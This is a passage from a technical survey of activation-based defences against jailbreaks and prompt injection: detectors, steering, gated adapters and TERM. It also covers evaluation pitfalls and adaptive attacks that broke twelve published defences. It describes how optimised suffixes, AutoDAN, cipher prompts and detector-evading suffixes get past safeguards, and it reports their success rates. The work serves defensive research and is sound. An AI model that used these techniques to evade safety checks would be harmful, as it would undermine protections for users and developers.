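Hu and colleagues built a detector on this idea called SALO (Sparse Activation Localization Operator), which takes the residual stream at every token in about eleven middle layers. It slides small windows over this grid, each three layers deep and two, three or five tokens wide, and computes learned features in each window. It keeps each feature's largest value across the prompt, and a final linear layer converts these values into a score. SALO has under 20 million trained parameters. The researchers trained it on about 5,500 labelled prompts, from which they had removed known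 jailbreaks.

Keeping the largest value matters because the signal is brief. If one token out of 100 has a signal of 9 and the others have none, the maximum is 9 but the average is 0.09. Replacing the maximum with an average reduced detection of AutoDAN prompts on Llama-3.1-8B from 100 per cent to zero.

The table compares SALO with a linear probe. The first four columns of results give the percentage of prompts flagged, with each threshold set to flag 10 per cent of the harmless questions in XSTest. The last column gives the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

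| Model | Detector | Plain harmful requests | Forced openings | Optimised suffixes | AutoDAN | AUROC on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Probe | 99.0 | 96.5 | 82.9 | 99.2 | 93.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SALO | 99.0 | 99.4 | 88.3 | 98.8 | 94.6 |
| Mistral-7B | Probe | 98.7 | 68.1 | 71.0 | 32.0 | 97.0 |
| Mistral-7B | SALO | 99.0 | 99.4 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 93.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Probe | 93.4 | 87.3 | 64.2 | 98.8 | 94.9 |
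| Llama-3.1-8B | SALO | 98.3 | 98.8 | 85.4 | 100.0 | 94.8 |

SALO is much more consistent than the probe, but the probe nearly matches it on Qwen and separates XSTest better on Mistral. Hu and colleagues write that SALO beats the probe on suffixes by up to 75 per cent on Mistral, but the gap in their own figures is 25.5 percentage points. A simple filter that flags improbable strings of text caught every suffix on all three models, but missed every AutoDAN prompt on Mistral.

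Most of SALO's improvement over the linear probe seems to come from examining every token and keeping the strongest response, rather than from using structure across layers and tokens. A version that processed each point on the layer-token grid separately caught 80.0 per cent of suffixes on Llama, compared with 85.4 per cent for the full version, and did about as well on the other tests.

Although suffixes can't change the activations of the request, they still reduce detection on Llama from 98.3 to 85.4 per cent, probably because of the final layer. A suffix can't remove a strong response that SALO has found in the request, but it can create strong responses of its own, and the final layer may count some of those as evidence that the prompt is harmless.

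Hu and colleagues also attacked SALO directly, optimising suffixes both to obtain a harmful answer and to lower SALO's score. Of 70 prompts, 11 escaped detection, but only one of those, a request for a dishonest product review, produced the unwanted answer. In most of the others, the suffix made the request unintelligible to the model. However, the test was mild, with only 50 optimisation steps. It also weighted evasion so heavily that the model gave harmful answers less often than under an ordinary suffix attack (7.0 against 25.7 per cent), and a more balanced attack might do better.

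SALO can detect a harmful request only if the request triggers the model's own refusal signal. That signal may never appear if the request is written in a code that the model handles poorly, so Hu and colleagues recommend decoding such inputs first. SALO also needs the model's activations, so only someone who hosts the model can run it.

### Measuring how unusual a prompt looks

Unlike the probe and SALO, which learn what harmful requests look like, a detector can learn what normal prompts look like and flag everything else. Derya and Sunar (2026) take this approach in *Revisiting JBShield* with Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). They developed RTV to replace an earlier detector, JBShield, after finding that attackers who knew how it combined its two internal signals could defeat it about half the time. JBShield's developers had reported no successful attacks.

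RTV describes each prompt by 15 numbers, which Derya and Sunar call its fingerprint. These are the cosine similarities between the model's activations and the refusal direction at three layers (18, 25 and 32 of Llama-3-8B) and at each of the last five tokens. From 100 harmless and 100 plain harmful prompts, RTV computes the average fingerprint μ of each group and its covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each number varies and which numbers rise and fall together. It then measures how far a new fingerprint f lies from each group:

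d = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)]

This Mahalanobis distance is large when a fingerprint differs from the average in a way that is unusual for that group. Suppose a fingerprint had only two numbers, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and that the two usually moved together, with a correlation of 0.8. The fingerprint (0.1, 0.1) would have a Mahalanobis distance of 1.05, because the two numbers are often slightly high together. The fingerprint (0.1, −0.1) is just as far from the average in straight-line distance, but its Mahalanobis distance would be 3.16, because one number is rarely high when the other is low.

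RTV's score is the smaller of the two distances:

M = min(d from harmless prompts, d from harmful prompts)

RTV flags a prompt when M exceeds a threshold that 95 per cent of the calibration prompts stay below. A plain harmful request should pass because it resembles other harmful requests. RTV relies on the model to refuse it. RTV is meant to catch prompts that resemble neither group, as an attack might if it suppressed refusal at one layer but not the next.

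The median score was 7.1 for the attack that had defeated JBShield and 2.7 for both harmless and harmful prompts. RTV caught all 164 of these attacks when the threshold allowed 5 per cent false alarms, and 133 (81.1 per cent) when it allowed 1 per cent. It still caught at least 97 per cent when Derya and Sunar calibrated it on only 20 prompts of each kind. They used no jailbreaks for calibration, but they chose the layers after studying how this attack behaved.

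RTV's results on nine other attacks, with 50 prompts each, were more uneven:

| Attack | JBShield, per cent detected | RTV, per cent detected |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 91 | 96 |
| Optimised suffixes | 98 | 88 |
| AutoDAN | 97 | 72 |
| Prompts revised by a second model | 77 | 58 |
| Requests translated into Zulu | 99 | 100 |
| Requests in Base64 code | 97 | 100 |
| Three other attacks | 97 to 100 | 100 |

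JBShield had the advantage of 30 examples of each attack and needed to be given the attack type. RTV did worst on prompts revised by a second model, which read like ordinary language and produce ordinary-looking activations. It scored perfectly on Zulu and Base64 prompts, but it flags whatever differs from its calibration prompts, so it might also flag a harmless question in Zulu. Derya and Sunar measured false alarms on prompts from the same two collections they used for calibration, so their results don't show whether it would.

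Derya and Sunar also attacked RTV with full knowledge of how it works. The better of two attacks succeeded on 7 per cent of prompts and took 13 times as many steps as the attack on JBShield. They attribute this resistance to a conflict between the attacker's two goals, which are to defeat refusal and to look harmless to RTV. To defeat refusal, the attacker has to move activations away from the refusal direction, but in their measurements harmless prompts align positively with it.

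That explanation seems to rest on a reversed sign. They compute the refusal direction by difference in means, so harmful prompts must on average lie further along it than harmless ones. They report the opposite, so they probably measured with the reversed vector. With the sign corrected, suppressing refusal moves a prompt towards the harmless group, as Arditi and colleagues observed, and the two goals are compatible. An attacker would still have to match 15 numbers at once, in layers that a suffix controls only indirectly, which may be the real reason RTV resists attacks.

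The published formula for the attack is another reason to doubt the 7 per cent figure. The attacker minimises a sum that includes a constant divided by the squared distance from the harmless group. This term shrinks as the distance grows, so it rewards prompts for looking less harmless, the reverse of its stated purpose. In a pilot test, the smallest weight on the term gave the highest attack success, which is consistent with the term hindering the attack. The formula may only be a misprint, but until someone checks the code, the figure is not a reliable estimate of what a well-designed attack could achieve. Derya and Sunar also tested only one model and did not let the attacker adjust the input embeddings directly.

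### Deciding when to act

A detector produces a score, and the developer has to decide how high the score must be before the system acts. The right threshold depends on how common attacks are, which test results usually don't show.

Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks. Its detector catches 95 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless requests. It therefore flags 95 attacks and 999 of the 99,900 harmless requests. Only 95 of the 1,094 flags are correct, or 8.7 per cent. In general, if a fraction p of requests are attacks, s is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate, then

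share of flags that are correct = ps / [ps + (1 − p)f]

In a typical test, with equal numbers of attacks and harmless requests, 99 per cent of the same detector's flags would be correct, and its F1 for attacks would be 0.97. On the service's real traffic, its F1 would be 0.16. Yin and colleagues used balanced test sets and chose the threshold that maximised F1 on validation data, so a service where attacks are rare would probably need a much stricter threshold.

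The published thresholds for the other detectors would cause the same problem. If RTV caught all 100 attacks in this example with 5 per cent false alarms, it would also flag 4,995 harmless requests, and only 2 per cent of its flags would be correct. SALO's threshold flags 10 per cent of XSTest, a set of unusually difficult questions. Hu and colleagues expect a negligible rate on everyday requests but have not measured it. For half of the flags to be correct in this example, the false alarm rate would have to be below about 0.1 per cent.

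One way to reduce false alarms is to use a detector that needs little compute to select requests for a slower, more accurate check. In the example, the second check would examine 1,094 requests instead of 100,000. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 90 attacks and 10 harmless requests would remain flagged, so 90 per cent of the flags would be correct. Real detectors are likely to do worse, because they tend to wrongly flag the same harmless questions. The second check also lowers the detection rate, since each stage misses 5 per cent of the attacks that reach it.

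A service can tolerate more false alarms when a flag only triggers a second check, which takes a little time, than when it blocks the answer to a legitimate user. A developer could also use the score to set the strength of a correction, so that a borderline request gets a small one.

### Blocking and conditional steering

The simplest response is blocking, in which the service stops the answer and shows a standard refusal. This needs no training data beyond the detector's, adds no computation beyond running the detector, and leaves unflagged requests unchanged. Attacks get through only when both the detector and the model's own refusals miss them. Over-refusal can only rise, because the detector adds its false alarms to the refusals the model already makes.

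Conditional activation steering, or CAST, changes the model's activations instead of stopping the answer. It compares the activations with a condition vector computed from example prompts, and adds a refusal vector r only when the match is close enough:

h′ = h + gαr, where g is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise

The strength α is fixed. The method needs example prompts for the two vectors but no training of the model, and it runs at close to normal speed. Since g is usually 0, ordinary requests should be unaffected. But if the condition wrongly triggers on a harmless request, the added refusal vector makes the model refuse it, which is about as bad for the user as having the request blocked.

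CAST's condition has proved to be its weak point. Yin and colleagues tested it as a detector on Qwen-7B, where it scored 0.611 and their own method scored 0.856. In *TERM*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the whole defence against seven attacks. On Llama-3.1-8B, CAST stopped every attack from two families of jailbreak templates but none of the requests written in cipher. The vector it adds is the same for every attack, so the condition probably did not recognise the cipher.

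### A correction that vanishes on harmless activations

AlphaSteer replaces the yes-or-no condition with a matrix. It computes the correction from the activation itself:

h′ = h + λΔh

AlphaSteer trains a matrix Δ to map harmful activations close to the refusal vector and harmless activations close to zero. To achieve the second aim, it restricts Δ to the null space of the harmless activations, meaning the directions in which they have no component.

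For example, suppose activations have three entries, and the third is 0 for every harmless activation. A matrix could multiply the third entry by a refusal vector r = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and ignore the other two. The correction is then zero for the harmless activation (2, 1, 0) and 3r = (1.8, 2.4, 0) for the harmful activation (2, 1, 3). With λ = 1, adding the correction changes the harmful activation to (3.8, 3.4, 3).

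This design needs no threshold, and the correction grows as the evidence gets stronger. A full matrix for vectors of 4,096 entries requires about 16.8 million multiplications per token at each layer where it acts, roughly 0.2 per cent of the computation in an 8-billion-parameter model. The training data must include both harmful activations and a varied set of harmless ones.

The guarantee covers only the harmless examples used in training. Real activations vary at least slightly in every direction, so a developer has to choose how little variation to treat as zero. A harmless request on an unfamiliar subject may have a component in the directions treated as empty, and AlphaSteer would then correct it. But an attack that brings the activations into the space of ordinary requests receives no correction. These are the same two errors that a detector with a threshold makes, except that the correction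 grows gradually instead of switching on at a cutoff.

### Gated adapters

Both CAST and AlphaSteer add a vector to the residual stream. A gated adapter can make a richer change, because it alters how the model processes the activation:

W′ = W + g(α/r)BA

W is an existing weight matrix, BA is a low-rank adapter, r is now the adapter's rank, and the constant α sets the adapter's overall scale. With r = 8 and α = 16, a fully open gate (g = 1) adds 2BA, a half-open gate (g = 0.5) adds BA, and a closed gate (g = 0) leaves the original model unchanged. A probe can supply g. The developer can train the adapter on attacks paired with either refusals or useful safe answers.

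The gate is meant to prevent the side effects of ordinary fine-tuning. As long as it stays shut, the model processes harmless requests with its original weights. But a gate that outputs small values instead of zero lets some of the correction through, and the effects can accumulate over many layers.

Timing also limits what the gate can do. The module can only correct layers after the one it reads, so a module that reads layer 20 can't correct layer 5 in the same pass. If it reads the end of the prompt, the stored keys and values for all the earlier tokens already come from the uncorrected weights. The developer can accept this and correct only the answer, or run the prompt a second time with the gate open, which takes more compute but only on flagged requests. A gate set once from the prompt also can't respond if the answer becomes harmful later.

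The adapter's matrices are small, so it adds little computation, but it has to stay separate from the weights because g changes from one request to the next.

### Correcting without a target

Dang and colleagues propose TERM (Target-free Entropy-guided Residual Modulation), which adjusts how much one of the model's own layers contributes as the model generates its answer. TERM uses neither a refusal direction nor a trained module. They argue that different jailbreaks produce such different activations that no single direction works for all of them.

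TERM reads how widely attention is spread. For a head that distributes its attention over K tokens in shares p₁ to p_K, the normalised entropy is

H = −(1/log K) Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

H is 1 when all tokens get equal attention and 0 when one token gets all of it. Shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.68. TERM averages this over the heads of one layer for the last part of the prompt, and again over the most recent tokens as the answer grows. It then subtracts the prompt's value and a small margin δ:

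ΔH = H (recent tokens) − H (prompt) − δ

A positive ΔH means attention has become more diffuse than it was on the prompt. TERM divides ΔH by a running estimate of its typical size, converts the result into a number between 0 and 1, and averages this number over time to get a control value C. If ΔH stays constant, the estimate soon matches its actual size, so the scaled result settles at 1 or −1 regardless of that size. A small but lasting increase in entropy therefore triggers almost the same correction as a large one.

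Finally, TERM changes the layer's contribution, which is the difference between the residual stream leaving the layer and the stream entering it:

ω = 1 − βC, but never below −1

new output = input + ω × (old output − input)

Suppose a layer receives (2, 1) and would normally output (3, 3), so it contributes (1, 2). If ω is 0.5, the output is (2.5, 2). If ω is −0.5, TERM subtracts half the contribution and the output is (1.5, 0).

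TERM needs both this reversal and the comparison with the prompt. When Dang and colleagues let TERM weaken the layer's contribution but not reverse it, the share of attacks stopped on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 97.0 to 41.7 per cent, barely above the 38.1 per cent for the undefended model. When they removed the comparison with the prompt, the model still stopped 93.7 per cent of attacks but refused 77.8 per cent of the harmless questions.

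The table gives the average success rate of the seven attacks, followed by the average over-refusal rate on two sets of harmless questions, XSTest and OKTest, all as percentages. InferAligner steers the model with guidance from a safer model, and AdaSteer adjusts its steering strength for each prompt.

| Defence | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 / 5.6 | 58.6 / 5.0 | 69.7 / 13.7 |
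| CAST | 36.6 / 5.0 | 58.0 / 4.4 | 65.9 / 18.1 |
| InferAligner | 28.1 / 19.5 | 34.1 / 6.6 | 29.3 / 25.6 |
| AdaSteer | 8.1 / 2.1 | 8.3 / 8.9 | 14.1 / 7.2 |
| TERM | 3.0 / 1.4 | 1.6 / 0.6 | 10.7 / 6.8 |

TERM had the best results on all three models. It needs no training, but a developer has to choose a layer for each model. With TERM, Llama ran at 94.3 per cent of its normal speed. The defended models' answers to ordinary requests won about half of their AlpacaEval comparisons with the undefended models, so general quality hardly changed.

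The gains were much smaller on most other models. Attack success fell from 33.3 to 31.6 per cent on Qwen3-8B and from 20.0 to 15.4 per cent on Qwen3-32B. On Qwen3-14B it fell from 27.3 to 20.9 per cent, while over-refusal rose from 2.9 to 7.4 per cent. The main exception was Qwen3-1.7B, where attack success fell from 55.4 to 13.0 per cent.

Requests in cipher account for part of this difference. They succeeded every time against the three undefended models in the table, but no more than 9 per cent of the time against the nine others, including one with only 0.6 billion parameters. The gap is so large that the two sets of tests may have scored answers differently, although Dang and colleagues say they compared each model with and without TERM under identical procedures.

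It is also unclear why attention entropy should reveal an attack. To choose the layers, Dang and colleagues measured how well entropy separated harmful requests from the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. The separation was nearly perfect in some layers, but mathematics problems also differ from harmful requests in length, wording and numbers. The low over-refusal on XSTest is better evidence, because its harmless questions resemble harmful ones. However, TERM also moved the activations of harmless requests away from refusal, which may be why the defended models refused fewer harmless questions than the originals.

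### Missed attacks and spoiled answers

These defences can fail because the reading step misses an attack or because the correction harms an ordinary answer, and the two failures need different repairs. CAST misses attacks written in cipher, so it never adds its refusal vector, and strengthening that vector would not help. InferAligner corrects too much. On Llama, it cut attack success by more than half but also more than tripled over-refusal.

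A developer can tell the failures apart by setting the gate by hand. If the model refuses an attack once the gate is forced open, the correction works and the problem is in the detector. If the model still complies, the correction is too weak or points the wrong way. Forcing the gate open on harmless requests shows how much damage each false alarm does, which helps in choosing the threshold. If the correction barely affects ordinary answers, the developer can use a sensitive detector even if it raises many false alarms.

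A knowledgeable attacker will try to cause the first failure deliberately. A single score that controls the whole defence gives such an attacker a clear target, especially if the weights are public and the score has a gradient. The tests on SALO and RTV are a start, but both used only suffixes. Dang and colleagues left adaptive and multi-turn attacks to future work. Anyone who can edit the model can delete the module, so these defences suit services that keep the model on their own servers.

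## How the redesigns are tested

TERM stopped nearly every attack in its developers' main tests, but nobody had designed those attacks to beat it. A reported attack success rate depends on the defence and on the tester's choices: which requests to use, how to attack, how many attempts to allow and how to decide whether an answer is harmful. Any one of these choices can change the rate by more than the gap between two defences.

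### Choosing the harmful requests

Most testers take their requests from public lists. AdvBench appeared in 2023 with the gradient-based search for adversarial suffixes. HarmBench's test set has 400 requests sorted by subject and type. JailbreakBench combines requests with a standard test procedure, and StrongREJECT includes written instructions for scoring answers.

AdvBench contains many near-duplicate requests, so *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) used a subset of 50 without them. A defence that handles one request probably handles its near-duplicates too, so a list of 200 requests in which 50 are nearly the same tests a defence about as thoroughly as a list of 150 different ones.

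A request is also useful only if the model refuses it when asked plainly. In *TeleAI-Safety*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) pooled four earlier lists and kept requests that well-trained models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 consistently refused. They tried to avoid requests that sound harmful only because of an added word such as "illegally", since a defence could pass the test on those by reacting to the word. Their final list has 342 requests in 12 categories.

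Benchmarks borrow from one another, so a developer can easily train on requests that later appear in the test. A related problem is choosing a version of a model that happens to resist the final attacks. To avoid this, Coalson and Hong chose among the ten versions of each fail-closed model by comparing them on 50 separate requests, using attacks made for the original model.

Using different prompts for training and testing does not help much if both sets come from the same list. The circuit-breaker Llama trained on XSTest answered most XSTest questions but only about half of the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak.

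### Judging the answers

Keyword judges only check for stock refusal phrases. StrongREJECT's instructions ask a language model for more. The judge decides whether the answer is a refusal (r = 1) or not (r = 0), then rates how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is, each from 1 to 5:

score = (1 − r)(s + c − 2)/8

An answer that doesn't refuse scores 0.625 if its ratings are 4 and 3, and 0.375 if they are 2 and 3. Nguyen and colleagues counted scores above 0.5 as successes.

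They ran eight attacks on three open models and compared a keyword judge, a trained classifier and the model Qwen3-30B following StrongREJECT's criteria. The average success rates, in per cent, were:

| Attack | Keywords | Classifier | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0 | 62.7 | 2.7 |
| Nested fiction | 66.0 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| Persuasive rephrasing | 62.0 | 6.7 | 52.7 |
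| All eight attacks | 68.3 | 20.0 | 26.8 |

Translation was the most successful attack according to two judges and the least successful according to the third. When Nguyen and colleagues read one model's 50 final answers to translated requests, they found that 31 just translated the request back into English. The keyword judge was wrong about those. They had no human labels for the other attacks, so the table doesn't show which judge was right about them. The classifier also scored only one answer per request, chosen by another model, while the other two judges scored all of them.

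Chen and colleagues compared 19 judges, which decide whether an attack has succeeded, on attacks against Vicuna-7B. For optimised suffixes, the success rate ranged from 0 to 95 per cent depending on the judge. Two judges that match text patterns gave 0 and 93 per cent. Even strong chat models gave different rates, with GPT-5 at 56 per cent and GPT-4 at 88 per cent.

Human labels allow a more direct check. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes 6,642 answers that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. When people labelled them, they found 1,437 harmful, or 22 per cent. (The paper prints 78 per cent next to that count, but its other figures suggest that the two percentages are swapped.) Four other judges, including the HarmBench classifier that Coalson and Hong used, did only slightly better than chance on average.

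The labelled set leaves out every answer the first judge considered safe, including the many clear refusals that any judge would recognise. The judges' accuracy must therefore be higher on all answers than on this set. But errors among flagged answers matter most, because those answers make up an attack success rate.

Judges can also miss harmful answers. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) compared a trained safety classifier with three general chat models. The classifier detected 97.4 per cent of the harmful answers, and the chat models detected between 6 and 65 per cent. Adding a single refusal sentence before a harmful answer changed the chat models' verdicts 39 to 88 per cent of the time. This matters for defences that train a model to refuse, because the model may begin with an apology and then answer anyway.

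Gao and *A Coin Flip for Safety* both recommend multiplying the measured success rate by the judge's precision. That removes false alarms but not missed answers. The full correction is

true rate = measured rate × precision / recall

Suppose a judge flags 10 of 100 answers as harmful, with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.4. Eight of the flagged answers are harmful, but the judge misses another 12, so the true rate is 20 per cent. Correcting for precision alone would lower the estimate from 10 to 8 per cent, moving it further from the true rate.

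The tester also has to measure the judge's precision on the defended model's answers. A good defence makes harmful answers rare, so most of the judge's flags may be false alarms, as with detectors run on ordinary traffic.

### Counting the attempts

An attacker who fails once can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

P(at least one success in K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

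If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.01, the probability of at least one success is 1 per cent for one attempt and about 60 per cent for 90. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama-2-7B the same 50 harmful requests with no jailbreak. No judge counted any successes with one answer per request. With 100, the keyword judge counted a success on every request and the Qwen3 judge on half of them.

Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless answers as harmful will flag at least one of 100 such answers 63 per cent of the time. The risk is greatest with Best-of-N, which can generate thousands of answers and keep the one the judge rates most harmful.

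The number of attempts allowed can change which of two attacks ranks higher. On Vicuna, an attack that rewrites the request succeeded 32 percentage points more often than nested fiction, but it could collect up to 25 answers per request, while nested fiction could collect only one. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed both attacks five answers, the rewriting attack's success rate was 50 points lower than that of nested fiction. They also reduced the number of separate searches the rewriting attack could run, so the limit on answers may not explain the whole change.

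### Measuring the side effects

Tests of over-refusal depend on the choice of questions as well. A defence can look harmless on XSTest and costly on the harder OR-Bench-Hard.

Coalson and Hong counted refusals of harmless questions by searching for keywords. This is reasonable for the defences they compared, which produce ordinary refusals, but it would be misleading for circuit breakers, because a garbled answer to a harmless question contains no refusal phrase and would count as helpful.

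General ability needs to be measured with more than one test. One baseline in the fail-closed study was fine-tuning on refusals that follow harmful openings. On Llama-3-8B, this training hardly affected average accuracy on six standard tests with fixed answers (61.2 before, 59.1 after), but the MT-Bench score for conversation fell from 6.4 to 3.8. On Gemma-2-9B, accuracy fell from 67.5 to 51.4, while the conversation score stayed at 6.8.

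### Stored, fresh and adaptive attacks

The easiest way to test a defence is to reuse prompts that worked on another model. This shows whether the defence stops known prompts, but they may fail even if the defence is weak, because a suffix computed for one set of weights often stops working after any change to those weights.

A tester can instead run the attack program afresh on the defended model. This test is much harder to pass, but it takes a lot of computation. Coalson and Hong estimate that their project used 5,200 GPU hours, about 80 per cent of them for making attacks and 6 per cent for training models.

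Even a fresh search can miss prompts that would break the model, because the defence disrupts the search. Adaptive attacks are meant to find those prompts by taking the defence's design into account. The attack on SALO, for example, optimised suffixes to lower SALO's score.

The main studies fall at different levels, and several include more than one:

| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| Stored or fixed prompts | ASIDE, on standard sets of injections; ProTransformer's 1.8 per cent result on Vicuna; three of the six attacks on fail-closed training (hand-written templates, persuasive rephrasings and reordered words) |
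| Optimised on the defended model | The other three attacks on fail-closed training (suffixes, AutoDAN and prompts revised by a second model); AIR; AttentionSwitch and ASGuard, as tested by Obidov and colleagues |
| Designed against the defence | SALO and RTV, by their own developers; JBShield and circuit breakers, by other researchers |

The attack in which Coalson and Hong removed newly found refusal directions is also meant to be adaptive, but it changes the model's activations, so only someone running the model can carry it out.

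An average over different levels of attack can hide the result that matters most. The average for fail-closed training gives fixed templates the same weight as attacks optimised on the defended model. Of the six attacks, the method did worst against FlipAttack, even though FlipAttack involves no optimisation.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

The broadest adaptive test so far is *The Attacker Moves Second*, by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and other organisations. They attacked twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. They used several kinds of automated attack and checked the successes by hand. For defences against prompt injection, they also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

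| Type of defence | Defence | Success of automated attacks, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Wording or marks in the prompt | Spotlighting | 99 |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | 95 |
| | RPO | 98 |
| Further training | Circuit breakers | 100 |
| | StruQ | 100 |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96 |
| Separate detector | Protect AI | 90 |
| | PromptGuard | 94 |
| | Model Armor | 90 |
| | PIGuard | 71 |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | over 80 |
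| | MELON | 95 |

The figures for Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and the four detectors come from tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Data Sentinel's figure is the model's accuracy on the task the attacker wanted it to do, which was about as high as it was without the defence. MELON's figure was 76 per cent when the attacker didn't know how the defence worked.

The study also shows that a stored attack can reveal little about a model's vulnerability. A standard injection never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defence, but an automated search succeeded in 75 per cent of scenarios. In 29 scenarios that both the search and the human contest covered, the search succeeded in 69 per cent, while at least one participant succeeded in each. The contest result measures what a crowd can do, because hundreds of people could attempt each scenario. The best participant who tried all 29 succeeded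 in 75 per cent.

Of the twelve defences tested in *The Attacker Moves Second*, only circuit breakers work by changing the model's internal states in the sense used in this report. The study did not test ASGuard, ReFAT, fail-closed training, ASIDE or AIR, so it can't show that they would fail. But it gives a strong reason to doubt low success rates from standard attacks, especially optimised suffixes, which many of those papers rely on. It describes gradient-based searches on text as still unreliable and recommends attacks that work directly on wording.

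### The value of making attacks harder

A defence that eventually fails may still be useful. In one scenario of the contest, 11.1 per cent of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, compared with 0.4 per cent when MELON protected it. An attacker would need about 250 attempts per success instead of 9, which helps a company that can suspend accounts or notice repeated failures. But MELON did not help GPT-5 on a low reasoning setting, where the success rate rose slightly, from 1.9 to 2.4 per cent.

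The automated search shows smaller gains. It needed a median of 13 queries to find its first success against Gemini 2.5 Pro without a defence, and 46 with PIGuard, the most resistant detector. These medians leave out scenarios where the search never succeeded, so they understate the protection. But PIGuard also made the system much less useful, cutting the share of ordinary tasks it completed from 74 to 39 per cent.

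Defenders can also object that many tests assume more access than users of a hosted chatbot have. The automated attack on circuit breakers used the model's probabilities for particular words, which a service can withhold. Access matters less for the injection defences, because contest participants broke them by writing text and watching what the system did.

*The Attacker Moves Second* considers a defence insecure if a day on a cluster of ordinary GPUs can defeat it. That standard suits an attacker with a lot to gain, or a model whose weights anyone can download. It is less suitable for casual misuse, and the paper accepts that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers. The developer therefore has to say which attacker the defence is meant to stop, using a testable claim such as "robust against people who can send 50 messages".

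The study also left out systems that plan their actions before reading any untrusted text, because its attacks could not have succeeded against them in most of the chosen scenarios. These systems work only for tasks that can be planned in advance, but for those tasks they give a stronger guarantee against injections than a model trained to ignore them.

### Comparing defences under one protocol

Figures from different papers are hard to compare because the number of attempts, the judge and the choice of requests all affect the result. Chen and colleagues tested 29 defences against 19 attacks on one model, Vicuna-7B. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded on 51 per cent of requests on average.

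The best defence was RA-LLM, which randomly removes parts of the prompt and checks whether the model still accepts it. Across the 19 published rates, RA-LLM averaged 13 per cent and ICD, which adds examples of safe answers to the prompt, averaged 15 per cent. Adversarial training on input embeddings averaged 25 per cent. JBShield and RePE, two defences that use internal representations, averaged 32 and 34 per cent. In this comparison, access to the model's internals brought no general advantage over much simpler methods.

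The ranking ignores over-refusal, so it does not show that the simple methods are better overall. Vicuna's weak safety training also leaves internal defences with a weaker refusal signal to use. The 29 methods did not include any that rescale heads or ablate refusal.

The defences are also specialised, which the averages do not show. A filter for improbable text reduced the success of optimised suffixes from 58 to 3 per cent. It reduced the success of Morpheus, an attack that adapts over several turns, only from 77 to 55 per cent according to the detailed results, although the paper's discussion gives the second figure as 33. The past-tense attack that ASGuard targets was the hardest to stop. It succeeded on 54 per cent of requests without a defence and on 35 to 54 per cent with a defence, depending on which of the 29 was used.

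Coalson and Hong compared fewer defences but used more models, and they also measured over-refusal and general ability. Their study is therefore a better guide to choosing between methods that retrain the model, though they developed one of the defences they compared.

### How much a small test can show

FlipAttack succeeded on 21 per cent of requests against the original Gemma-2-2B and on none of 200 against the fail-closed version. The true rate need not be zero. If it is u, the probability of seeing no successes in n independent trials is

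(1 − u)ⁿ

For a 95 per cent confidence interval, the upper limit is the value of u that makes this probability 2.5 per cent:

u = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)

If none of 200 trials succeeds, the upper limit u on the true success rate is about 1.8 per cent. With 50 trials and no successes, the limit is 7.1 per cent, and it takes 368 trials without a success to bring it below 1 per cent.

The risk from a 1.8 per cent attack success rate depends on how the successes are spread across requests. If every request has a 1.8 per cent chance of success on each attempt, an attacker who tries any one request 100 times has about an 84 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If 1.8 per cent of requests always succeed and the rest never do, repeating a request doesn't help. A test with a single attempt per request can't distinguish the two cases.

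Comparisons between defences are uncertain too. Gemma-2-9B answered 38 of 50 XSTest questions (76 per cent) after fail-closed training and 37 (74 per cent) after latent adversarial training, a difference of one question.

Coalson and Hong compared average attack success between methods by resampling their test prompts 10,000 times and recalculating the difference each time. The 95 per cent interval for fail-closed training ran from 0.89 percentage points below latent adversarial training to 0.002 points above it, so it just included zero.

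These intervals measure chance variation within one test, including variation across requests of the same kind. They do not account for attacks that nobody tried, so even zero successes in 10,000 trials with stored suffixes would not rule out success by an adaptive attacker.

### Tests to pass before claiming robustness

A redesign has a reasonable claim to be called robust, against a stated kind of attacker, if it passes these tests:

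1. The harmful and harmless test requests come from sources that the developers did not use for training or tuning. The undefended model refuses the harmful ones when asked plainly.
2. Attacks still fail when testers optimise them on the finished model. Every defence in the comparison faces the same number of attempts, and the results show how success rises as that number grows.
3. An attack aimed at the specific mechanism also fails. For a detector, that means prompts optimised to lower its score. If the weights are public, it includes searching for new refusal directions and adjusting the input embeddings.
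4. Skilled people who know how the defence works can't break it within a realistic time, including in conversations of several turns.
5. Human reviewers check a sample of the answers, including some that the automated judge considered harmless.
6. The model still answers difficult harmless questions, holds a normal conversation and does about as well as before on tests with fixed answers.
7. The result holds for several model families and repeated training runs, and the developers publish the number of trials and a confidence interval with each success rate.

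## Whether locating the weakness shows where to repair it

A redesign can pass all these tests because of its extra training, even if the mechanistic analysis contributed nothing. Methods such as ASGuard assume that the component that causes a failure is also the best place to repair it. Researchers who tested this assumption on other kinds of failure found little support for it.

### Editing facts

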